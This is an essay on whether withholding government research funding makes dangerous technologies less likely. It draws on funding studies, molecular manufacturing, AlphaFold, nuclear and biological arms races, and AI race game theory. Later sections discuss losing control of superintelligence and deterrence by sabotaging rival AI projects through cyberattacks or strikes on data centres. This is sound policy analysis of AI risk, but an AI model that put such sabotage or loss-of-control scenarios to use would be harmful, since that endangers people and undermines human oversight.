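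The audits that begin in 2027 will provide some evidence about how companies respond to serious faults. If a company holds back a profitable model because an auditor finds one, private development under outside review will look safer than its critics expect. If companies release models despite such findings, and government agencies in the same position have usually stopped, the case for a national project will be much stronger.

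## Would the technology arrive without government money?

Cancelling a dangerous program does little good if others would readily develop the technology anyway, and it may even leave the work to people the government can't control. Companies pay for three-quarters of American research, but they wouldn't necessarily take over whatever the government dropped.

Economists have studied part of this question by looking at what companies do when public money rises or falls.

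### How companies respond to public money

Government spending could increase or reduce company research. If there are only so many rocket engineers, a government that hires more of them leaves fewer for companies. But a government contract may pay for a laboratory that a company then uses for its own projects.

Comparing industries that get a lot of public money with those that get little won't show which effect is larger, because governments choose where to spend. If they support struggling industries whose companies do little research, public money will look useless even where it helps. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, got around this problem by using defence budgets, which rise and fall because of wars, elections and terrorist attacks. They predicted how much each industry would gain if it received its usual share of any increase. If aerospace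 normally gets 40% of a country's defence research money and textiles get 0.1%, an extra $1 billion should bring aerospace $400 million and textiles $1 million. A terrorist attack has little to do with how well aerospace laboratories are doing, so if aerospace companies then raise their own research spending more than textile companies do, the public money is probably the reason.

Across 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, a 10% increase in government research funding led to 5 to 6% more private research. For individual French companies, the increase was about 1.2%. Moretti and colleagues estimate that $3.0 billion of defence research in the American aerospace industry in 2002 led companies to spend $1.9 billion more of their own money, or about 64 cents for each public dollar.

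Companies might instead have spent more on research because they expected the government to buy more planes. Moretti and colleagues tested this by checking whether military pay or purchases other than research predicted private research. Neither did, which makes the explanation less likely, though they couldn't rule it out.

The same study found that when higher American defence spending brings more research money to the US chemical industry, German chemical companies do more research too. Foreign companies' research therefore depends partly on American public money.

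Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023, revised December 2025) followed the effects for much longer in *The Returns to Government R&D*. They identified 257 large changes to the research budgets of five US agencies between 1947 and 2019, then read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each one. They excluded 46 changes that were responses to short-term economic conditions, such as those in stimulus packages, and tracked the economy for up to 15 years after the others.

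Extra civilian government research did not raise productivity at first, but did from about the eighth year onward. Fieldhouse and Mertens put the return at 140 to 210%. The accumulated stock of this research has averaged 3.9% of GDP, so increasing it by 1% costs about 0.039% of GDP. They estimate that this increase directly raises output by about 0.06%, which is about 1.5 times the cost, a return of roughly 150% a year.

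They found little evidence that defence research brought any lasting gain in productivity. About five years after an increase in defence research, companies had built up as much as 85 cents of extra research of their own for each public dollar, but that total later fell as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. An increase in civilian research brought at most 20 cents of extra private research per public dollar.

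Both results could be right, because Moretti and colleagues measured what companies do the year after public funding changes. A cut to defence research would then reduce private research for several years and might eventually increase it. The two studies disagree more about productivity, because Moretti and colleagues did find gains from defence research. The economist Matt Clancy suggests in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that some of those gains may have come from civilian research, since countries often raise both budgets together.

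Both studies weaken the assumption that companies would have done the government's research anyway. But they measure how much companies spend, not whether anyone would have made a particular discovery. Productivity also doesn't measure danger. Defence research could be extremely dangerous without raising business productivity, because no business can use a better warhead. Someone who agrees with von Neumann that danger comes from technological power in general might instead worry most about the civilian research that raises productivity.

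### How often two people make the same discovery

More direct evidence on replaceability comes from how often scientists beat each other to a result. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several estimates. In a 1966 survey, 1.2% of scientists said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% of projects end that way. In structural biology, where scientists register nearly every protein structure they work out, separate teams were working on the same protein at the same time in 2.9% of cases.

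If one scientist drops an idea and the chance that somebody else publishes it stays the same every year, the odds after 20 years look like this:

| Chance each year that somebody else publishes it | Chance that nobody has after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 67% |
| 3% | 54% |
| 10% | 12% |

Clancy uses the 10% figure to illustrate an obviously important idea. Such ideas attract far more people. The most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy concludes that science has plenty of backup for ideas that look important in advance and very little for ideas whose importance becomes clear only later.

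Cutting government research is less likely to prevent a technology that many others could foresee and invent. Once scientists had split the uranium atom and published the result, physicists in several countries saw that a bomb might be possible, and their governments began looking into it, although only the United States spent enough to finish one during the war. The surprises that the 2013 commenter feared are much less likely to be invented by someone else, so cutting the research behind them could delay them for decades. But nobody knows which research that is, so a government would have to cut broadly and would lose unexpected vaccines as well as weapons.

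These rates probably overstate how often discoveries would still be made without public money. Many of the competing scientists have government grants, so a government that stopped funding a whole field would also stop most of the people who could have made the same discovery instead.

### Molecular manufacturing

The commenter feared molecular manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s. His machines would position reactive molecules precisely, so that they bond where the designer wants.

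Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made the word "nanotechnology" famous, but its meaning soon broadened. President Clinton made the National Nanotechnology Initiative a "top priority" in the 2001 budget, according to the Clinton White House. The Foresight Institute's *An overview of nanotechnology* explains that the initiative covered matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres in size. A great deal of chemistry and materials science fits that description. Carbon nanotubes count as nanotechnology, but GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* notes that they don't let anyone program a machine to build large objects.

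There was a good reason to adopt the nanotechnology label, because the National Science Foundation's funding for the field roughly doubled from $97 million in 2000 to an estimated $199 million in 2002, according to the National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002). Drexler objected to where the money was going, and in *Dear Mr. President* he urged the government to make molecular machines a central priority of the initiative. Some members of Congress seem to have thought they were already funding that work. According to The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, one senator compared nanotechnology to building a sculpture "atom by atom", but virtually all the money went to more ordinary research.

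In 2003 Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. Self-assembly means letting molecules join up by themselves, as they do when water freezes, so it isn't what Drexler had proposed. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) also considered his idea. It found that his calculations used accepted science, but said nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient his machines would be. It recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. Three years later, Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that the federal government had not funded even these experiments. The U.S. Department of Energy has since funded some work on building structures with atomic precision.

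Most of the recent progress comes from a company in Ottawa, CBN Nano Technologies. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe how they put pairs of carbon atoms in chosen places:

1. They stand molecules upright on a surface at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Each molecule carries two carbon atoms under an iodine cap.
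2. They hold a flat piece of silicon above the molecules and use voltage pulses to knock two hydrogen atoms off it, which leaves a reactive spot.
3. They remove the iodine cap from one molecule, line the molecule up with the spot and switch off the voltage.
4. They bring the two surfaces together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each attempt, until the carbon pair bonds to the silicon and stays there when they pull back.

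Cowie and colleagues arranged 18 carbon atoms in an X this way. They also added a second pair of atoms to the first, making a chain of four. The basic step worked in 184 of 197 attempts. Building two chains side by side takes four transfers, with success rates between 84% and 97%, so the whole sequence should work about 70% of the time if nobody corrects mistakes.

This is impressive chemistry, but it is a very long way from a nanobot. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is less than one in a thousand, and a grain of sand contains more than a billion billion atoms. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* notes that the team can inspect each result before continuing, and that in related work they found and removed a misplaced silicon atom. Biostasis publishes on cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them, and would like molecular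 repair to work, but it also acknowledges that the reactions happen one at a time and use up the tools.

The effort began privately. Nanofactory Corporation was working on the idea by 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company, which makes passports and banknotes, bought the firm in 2017, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. In 2019 the Government of Canada announced $40 million for Canadian Bank Note (*Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*, 2019). The company was to provide the other $180 million of the project's planned $220 million cost, BetaKit reported. Since it had bought Nanofactory two years before the grant, it would probably have carried on without the government, though perhaps on a smaller scale.

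American government money seems to have done little to speed up molecular manufacturing directly. It may have helped indirectly, since the Ottawa team removes hydrogen atoms with a method that a group at the University of Illinois, a public university, pioneered in the 1990s. But IBM researchers invented the microscope that the method depends on.

Habryka suggested that the government stalled the field instead. Researchers with nanotechnology grants did have a reason to play down Drexler's ideas, because public fear of runaway nanobots could have threatened their funding. If Congress had paid for the recommended experiments in 2006, somebody might have placed those carbon atoms years earlier. But IEEE Spectrum's *Is a lack of government funding holding back molecular nanotechnology* expresses doubt that money was the obstacle. The physicist Richard Jones, replying to Keiper, similarly said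 that the chemistry had turned out harder and less useful than people expected. He also estimated that at least two-thirds of the world's nanotechnology research happened outside the United States, where the quarrel over Drexler hardly mattered.

The private effort supports the doubters. Its backers shared Drexler's goal, and they still needed about 18 years to build a four-atom chain. A lack of federal money can explain some of the delay, but the work was clearly very difficult. In October 2013, when the commenter hoped a shutdown would slow this technology, the people who later achieved it already worked for a private company.

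### Protein folding

The commenter also feared that NIH research on protein folding would lead to nanobots. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes so accurately that many biologists considered the prediction problem largely solved. Nobody has used it to build a nanobot, but it shows how a company can take over the last step of a project that governments paid for.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that began at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 1971. Scientists had worked out most of those structures one at a time with public money. At a common estimate of $100,000 each, the structures would cost about $17 billion to replace. Probably no company would have paid that much and waited decades for a program that didn't yet exist.

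Even so, by 2013 it was too late to prevent AlphaFold by cutting the NIH's budget. The Protein Data Bank passed 100,000 structures in 2014, more than half the number AlphaFold later used. The NIH ended a large program to map protein structures in 2015, and AlphaFold 2 still appeared in 2020. After DeepMind outlined its method, a university group in Seattle built a program that came close to its accuracy within months.

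How replaceable protein folding research was depends on which part a government might have cancelled, and when. The prediction program was highly replaceable by 2020. The public archive probably wasn't replaceable at all in the 1970s, but nobody then had any reason to see it as a step towards a dangerous technology.

### Artificial intelligence

AI depended on military money from early on. The US Office of Naval Research paid for the perceptron, a 1958 forerunner of today's neural networks. In 1963 the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million for a computing project that included its AI group, and then paid about $3 million a year. Computers also owe a lot to the military. Moretti and colleagues mention computers, semiconductors and the internet among the successes that supporters of defence research cite.

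The military also withdrew its support for AI research twice, which gives some idea of what happens when a government stops paying. In 1969 Congress told the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose. DARPA became less willing to pay for open-ended AI research, and in the mid-1970s it cancelled a speech-understanding program that had disappointed it. Britain also made deep cuts after a critical report in 1973. American funding returned in 1983, when DARPA began a computing program that eventually cost about $1 billion, partly because Japan had announced an ambitious project. By 1987 DARPA was cutting AI funding again.

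Many researchers left the field or stopped calling their work AI, but the research continued. A private foundation and the Office of Naval Research supported the 1986 paper that popularised the main method for training neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote it, moved to Canada the next year, partly because he disliked taking military money. In 2012 his group in Toronto used two graphics cards made for video games to train a network that recognised images far better than its rivals.

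It's hard to say how much the military's withdrawals of funding delayed today's AI. Neural networks needed much faster chips and far more data than anyone had in 1975, so steady funding might have produced better ideas without bringing today's AI much sooner. The chips came largely from companies selling to gamers, who would have bought them whatever DARPA did. But with more researchers in the field, someone might have noticed earlier that those chips could train neural networks.

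Companies now have ample reason to pay for AI research themselves. American companies spent about a third as much on AI research in 2023 as the federal government budgeted for all research in 2024. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. If the Pentagon stopped funding AI research, work on general-purpose models would hardly slow down. Companies would be much less likely to replace government funding for systems that only an army would buy, such as software for choosing targets.

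A government would have had its best chance of preventing advanced AI by withholding money in the 1960s, when few others were funding the research. But hardly anyone then could have known which projects to cancel. The danger is much easier to see today, but so is the potential profit, which gives private investors a reason to fund the work without government money.

### Measuring replaceability

The studies that come closest to measuring replaceability are in medicine. In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy describes work with Pierre Azoulay, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat that used reviewers' scores to identify the grants a 40% smaller NIH would have cut first. More than half of the new drugs they examined cite at least one publication from those grants, but only fourteen have patents that directly acknowledge support from them. Neither figure measures how many of the drugs would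 exist without the grants. A company might have found another route, or another scientist might have published the same result a year later.

Rejected grant applications could help answer this, because each describes a result that somebody wanted to achieve. Researchers could take applications that scored just above and just below the funding cutoff, since these were about equally promising. Judges who didn't know which applications had won funding would then record when anyone first achieved each result and who had paid for the work. If results from the funded applications appeared after four years on average and those from the rejected ones after six, government money had brought the funded results forward by about two years.

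Someone with a different government grant can be the first to achieve what a rejected applicant proposed, so the judges should separately count the results that appeared without any public money. They would also need to check places where a government had abandoned a whole field, as Britain nearly did with AI in the 1970s.

Finally, other experts could rate each result as dangerous, protective or neither. If private funders had produced most of the dangerous results in a field within a year or two, but most of the protective ones were still missing after ten years, cutting that field's public funding would probably make the world less safe. If the dangerous results were the ones still missing, the commenter would have a strong case for cutting the funding.

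## Does restraint by one country slow its rivals?

When a government stops funding a weapon, companies rarely take over the work, but another government might. So whether stopping makes the world safer depends on how other governments react.

Scholars of international relations call the underlying problem a security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, others feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose two countries would both prefer that nobody had a certain weapon. If one starts research in case the other does, the other sees a threat and starts too, and both end up with a weapon neither wanted.

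If fear drives an arms race, a country that visibly holds back should calm its rival and slow it down. But the rival may keep going because it wants the weapon anyway or doesn't believe the other country has stopped. Restraint would then give the lead to a rival that may be less careful.

### The German bomb

The United States began work on an atomic bomb because refugee physicists feared that Germany would build one first. German scientists had started in 1939, but in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the project. By the end of the war, the German physicists still hadn't built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

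The Americans didn't know this. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, give uncertainty about Germany's progress as part of the reason the United States put speed ahead of safety. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about Germany, said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." (Emery-Xu and colleagues have him writing this to Roosevelt, who had died two years earlier.)

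In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project after hearing that the Germans had given up, but nearly everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July. By then its leaders wanted the bomb for the war against Japan, and some also hoped it would give them more leverage over the Soviet Union.

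Emery-Xu and colleagues built a mathematical model of races like this. Each state chooses how much effort to put into safety, which slows it down. The winner's safety effort determines the chance of avoiding a disaster that would harm everyone. In the model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close put less effort into safety to get ahead. On average, knowing each other's positions makes the race safer unless even a small lead almost guarantees victory.

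In November 1944, documents found in Strasbourg showed that Germany was far behind the United States in developing an atomic bomb. This should have let the Americans slow down, but they didn't, because they had found other uses for the bomb. A model with one rival and one prize leaves out those other uses.

In 1942 Germany scaled back its work on an atomic bomb, while the US Army took over the American project and expanded it. The Americans didn't know that Germany had scaled back, so the German decision couldn't reassure them. But Germany made that decision because a bomb looked too slow to build, so the case doesn't test deliberate restraint. It also doesn't show that the United States could safely have held back, since nobody there could count on Germany failing.

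American secrecy also alarmed a scientist in the Soviet Union, then an ally. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on splitting the atom. He guessed that the research had become secret because it could lead to a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb program.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. According to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the US Atomic Energy Commission then had to decide whether to recommend an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, and it told the president that such a bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

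In October 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers met under Oppenheimer, and none of the eight members present supported the effort to build a hydrogen bomb. They didn't oppose nuclear weapons in general, and their report urged more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield (General Advisory Committee, 1949). But they saw no limit to how destructive a hydrogen bomb could be.

Six members wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally, hoping to limit the "totality of war" by example. They thought an American program wouldn't deter a Soviet one. If the Soviet Union ever used a hydrogen bomb, they argued, the United States could do comparable damage with its large stock of atomic bombs.

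The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite every country to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought that if a country broke the pledge and tested one, the United States could very probably detect the test even without inspectors.

President Truman overruled the committee on January 31, 1950, after the debate had become public. *The Secret of the Soviet Hydrogen Bomb*, in Physics Today, points out that nobody yet knew how to build the weapon.

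Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb by 1950. Goncharov's *Thermonuclear Milestones* (1996) dates the first documented Soviet proposal to September 1945. His *The Race Accelerates* reports that one team of theorists had studied the problem since 1946 and another since 1948. American restraint in 1950 therefore couldn't have stopped Soviet research from starting.

American restraint might have kept Soviet research on the hydrogen bomb slower. Goncharov, a physicist at the main Russian weapons laboratory, reports that within four days of Truman's order, a high-level Soviet committee discussed how to advance work on the bomb. On February 26 the Soviet government ordered its scientists to build one, with a target date of 1954. After the first large American test, in November 1952, the security chief Lavrenti Beria told the scientists to make every effort. They tested a 400-kiloton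 bomb in August 1953.

The Americans also gave away information by testing. Accounts of a huge explosion in March 1954 convinced Soviet physicists that a much better method existed. They worked it out by the end of April and tested a bomb that used it in November 1955.

The timing doesn't prove that Truman's order caused the Soviet one. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) traces the high-priority program to the Soviet Union's own success with the atomic bomb in August 1949, though it also mentions a perceived American threat. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, later wrote that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and continued their program.

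Even if Sakharov was right, waiting might not have put the United States at much of a disadvantage. If it had done nothing until the Soviet test of August 1953 and then taken 33 months, as it did from Truman's order to its first large test, it would have tested its own bomb in about May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union tested its more powerful bomb. The United States had more than 2,000 atomic bombs by then, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union. The Soviet bomb might also have come later without the American tests to spur the work.

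Herbert York, a former head of one of the two American weapons design laboratories, came to a similar view in Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judging that the committee had been "basically correct". But his judgment relies on hindsight. The committee could say only that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and an American program that started in 1953 might have taken longer than 33 months. And because Truman overruled the committee, nobody knows how the Soviet government would have responded to a pledge.

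### Biological weapons

*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up its own, without asking for anything in return.

At first this seemed to work. The Soviet Union dropped its opposition to a separate treaty on biological weapons in March 1971 and signed one in April 1972, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. But at about the same time, it secretly began a massive expansion of its biological weapons program, which ran from the 1920s into the 1990s. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which describes a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, calls the program by far the largest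 and most sophisticated any nation has undertaken.

The Soviet biological weapons program is the best historical evidence against trusting a rival to copy one's restraint. But Soviet leaders may not have believed that the United States had disarmed. American intelligence had used a double agent to feed them false reports of a secret US biological weapons program. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet program, said he believed the US program existed until he visited American facilities in 1991 and found nothing. If his superiors believed in it too, they were responding to a supposed threat rather than exploiting American restraint.

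Nixon also gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, because the US had thousands of nuclear weapons. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, offers the plausible explanation that American planners feared poorer countries would get biological weapons as a cheap answer to the US nuclear arsenal. Renouncing the weapons misleadingly suggested that they had little military use. A country that saw through this message would have had no reason to renounce them too.

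The American decision could still have reduced the total danger. Suppose the two countries' programs were equally likely to cause a catastrophe in any given year. Ending one would halve the total risk, so the total would end up higher than before only if the other program became more than twice as dangerous. Only Soviet growth that the American decision caused should count against that decision, and nobody knows how much of the growth it caused.

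The Soviet Union could hide the expansion of its biological weapons program because the 1972 treaty had no inspections and a plant that grows germs for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. A large hydrogen bomb test is far harder to hide, so Fermi and Rabi's pledge might have been more likely to last than the treaty, even with the same Soviet government.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

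People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually argue that whoever builds it first will have a decisive military advantage, and that rival governments know this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both premises but argues that they are reasons not to race.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that even the winner of a race to superintelligence would probably be worse off than if nobody had raced. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack it or steal from it. An advantage that large would also probably require AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. And the people who controlled such a system could overpower their own country's institutions as easily as they could defeat a foreign army.

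This changes the kind of game the two countries are playing. The table shows the value to one country of each outcome. The numbers for the trust dilemma are Katzke and Futerman's, and the prisoner's dilemma changes just one of them. (Their printed table works only if the second country's payoff comes first in each pair.)

| This country's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 10 | 0 |
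| Race, in a trust dilemma | 2 | 1 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 10 each if both had paused. In a trust dilemma, a country races only if it expects its rival to race. If it expects the rival to pause, it prefers to pause too, because it would then get 10 instead of the 2 it would get by racing.

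Each country then needs some confidence that the other will pause, but not certainty. If *p* is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Pausing is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Even poor inspections might provide that much confidence.

But the low threshold depends on treating defeat by a rival as only slightly worse than a race. A government that feared conquest might rate pausing alone at −20 instead of 0, and would need to be more than 72% sure that its rival was pausing before pausing itself.

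Katzke and Futerman's example shows how fear of a rival can lead a state to build a dangerous technology. Suppose the United States believes that it would have a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it built it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States holds back. Suppose it also considers these two outcomes equally bad. A state that cares only about its survival will then go ahead. If inspections lowered the 20% to 5%, the same state would hold back.

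### When a pause serves both countries

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad an AI catastrophe must look before two self-interested countries would pause. In their model, a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs *C*. If *C* is 5, the catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good. Racing makes a country faster but gives it a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. If the rival is pausing, a country should pause too when:

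*C ≥ W × q × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) ÷ 0.15 − 1*

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything), *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, and *σ* measures how uncertain the technology is. If the two countries are equally capable (*q* = 0.5), the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and *σ* is 0.1, the right-hand side is about 1.6.

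A country needs a stronger reason to pause while its rival races. Roussel and colleagues' formulas give these thresholds for equal rivals:

| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, *σ* = 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Loser still gets 30% of the value of winning, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

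In the first row, both countries race if *C* is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values they face a trust dilemma, in which either outcome is stable. A pause becomes easier when the countries have less to fear from losing, and when neither can be confident that it would win by racing.

Unequal rivals can end up in a worse position. Suppose the winner takes everything, *σ* is 0.1, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader should then pause once *C* passes about 1.4, even if the other country races. The country behind keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. If both put *C* at 2, the leader pauses and the country behind races, as opponents of restraint predict.

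The model may make pausing look better than it is. In the model, a country that pauses can still build superintelligence, but more slowly and with no chance of causing a catastrophe. If a pause only reduced the 15% risk to 10%, leaders would have less reason to choose it.

Leaders' choices also depend on how bad they think a catastrophe would be, whatever the truth. Extinction would surely be more than nine times as bad as winning is good, but a president who doubts it could happen won't act on that. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a moratorium now, though they see that room growing as experts and voters become more worried. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

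### Sabotage as a brake

A country that could stop its rival's AI project might not need the rival's goodwill. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect any state that bids for dominance through AI to face sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would start with spying, move on to covert interference and open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Because each side knows the other could do this, neither would try to seize control.

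Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this standoff to a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armies want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, so without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. The Soviet Union did such secret work on biological weapons after agreeing to ban them. They also think a state can't easily protect its project, because a large underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get in.

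Sabotage works as a deterrent only if a rival can see the dangerous project in time and is willing to act. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt both. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it's unclear whether cyberattacks could stop such a project. Bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively.

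The threat might therefore fail while a project is easy to stop and succeed only once stopping it could start a war. That fits Barnett and Scher's high rating for the risk of war in this scenario.

### Whether China is racing

If China isn't trying to reach superintelligence first, an American sprint to beat it there could start a race. Rendall and colleagues argue that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They don't see the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little public evidence that Chinese leaders are trying to get there before the United States. They add that much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which would benefit from it. The US government has also allowed some exports of advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race.

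This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A government with a secret project would also look relaxed in public, as the Soviet Union did in 1972. Some Chinese companies also talk openly about superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to reach it, with more than $53 billion in investment. A company's ambition doesn't show what Beijing wants, but Chinese companies could pursue superintelligence without a government order, as American companies have.

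Still, the Soviet documents on the hydrogen bomb give some reason to fear provoking a rival. Soviet theorists had studied the weapon for years before Truman's announcement, but their government ordered it built less than four weeks afterward. If Chinese work on superintelligence is at a similar stage, an American crash program could prompt a similar order.

### The case for keeping a lead

Many Americans would rather stay ahead than depend on Chinese intentions. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. Aschenbrenner argues that staying ahead also helps safety, because a country with a comfortable lead can slow down at the most dangerous moment, spend the time on making AI safe, and negotiate from a stronger position.

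For example, suppose the United States is nine months ahead and making superintelligence safe takes six months of extra work. It can do all that work and still finish three months ahead. If it is only three months ahead to begin with, it has to choose between skipping half the work and coming second. On this view, slowing down too early wastes time that would be more valuable later.

The argument depends on the leader using its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced a goal of global AI dominance but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right aims. They also object to Aschenbrenner's assumption that China would neither attack before the United States finished nor refuse its terms afterwards. In 1950 the United States went ahead with the hydrogen bomb even though it had a large lead in atomic bombs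 and could probably have detected a Soviet hydrogen bomb test.

A lead can also shrink through theft. Soviet spies took plans from the American bomb project, and Katzke and Futerman warn that China could steal an AI model in the same way. If it did, a faster American program would also speed up the Chinese one. Restraint by the leader would slow a rival that depends on copying, whatever the rival's intentions.

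The leader can also share what it learns about safety without slowing down. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the coded locks on its own nuclear weapons, because a stolen Soviet warhead would have endangered Americans too. The same reasoning applies to AI, since no country benefits when its rival loses control of it.

### Checking on intentions and on data centres

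A pause that both countries can verify would be better than relying on a lead, but arms control agreements are rare. Katzke and Futerman, following the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, attribute this to the difficulty of letting inspectors see enough to catch cheating without revealing military secrets. Inspections work best when the technology isn't used throughout the economy and its military uses are easy to tell apart from civilian ones.

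Ordinary AI fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence projects would pass, because they would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. But satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually allow superintelligence to be built on ordinary hardware, which would make it as easy to hide as a germ laboratory.

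Governments could test inspections before relying on them. Each country could set aside a large data centre and secretly run a forbidden kind of AI training there on randomly chosen days, alongside ordinary work. Inspectors from the other country would try to identify those days from power readings and chip records. Each host would then check whether the inspectors had learned anything they shouldn't have.

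Evidence about China's intentions would have to come from how it responds when the United States changes course. The United States could announce a short limit on its largest training runs, lasting no longer than its lead over China, and let China verify its compliance. Intelligence agencies could then watch whether the largest Chinese runs slowed down and whether Beijing was moving its best chips and researchers into guarded projects.

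If the inspectors caught nearly every forbidden run and China slowed down too, even someone who now favours racing should prefer a mutual pause. But if the inspectors missed most of them and China sped up while the American limit was in force, someone who now favours restraint should accept that the United States needs to keep its lead.

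## Would slower military AI research reduce risk?

An American limit on the largest training runs would mostly restrict companies. The 2013 commenter hoped a government shutdown would slow a narrower group, the military researchers developing AI. Whether slowing their work would still make the world safer depends partly on what the military now spends its AI money on.

### What the Pentagon is buying

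For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and related technology, the first time it had listed autonomy as a separate category, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. About 70% of the money was for drone aircraft, including remotely piloted ones that may use little AI. The request spread the money across 348 budget lines, according to Sherman's *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (2025). The final 2026 spending law also added $3.7 billion for early-stage military research on AI, materials, sensors and hypersonic engines, according to Forecast International's *Analyzing the Final FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026).

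The 2027 request is far larger. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) (the administration's name for the Defense Department) includes $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy:

| Item | Request |
|---|---|
| Drones and defences against drones | $53.6 billion |
| AI computing infrastructure | $46.0 billion |
| Classified "AI-enabled deterrence" | $2.4 billion |
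| AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance | $0.5 billion |

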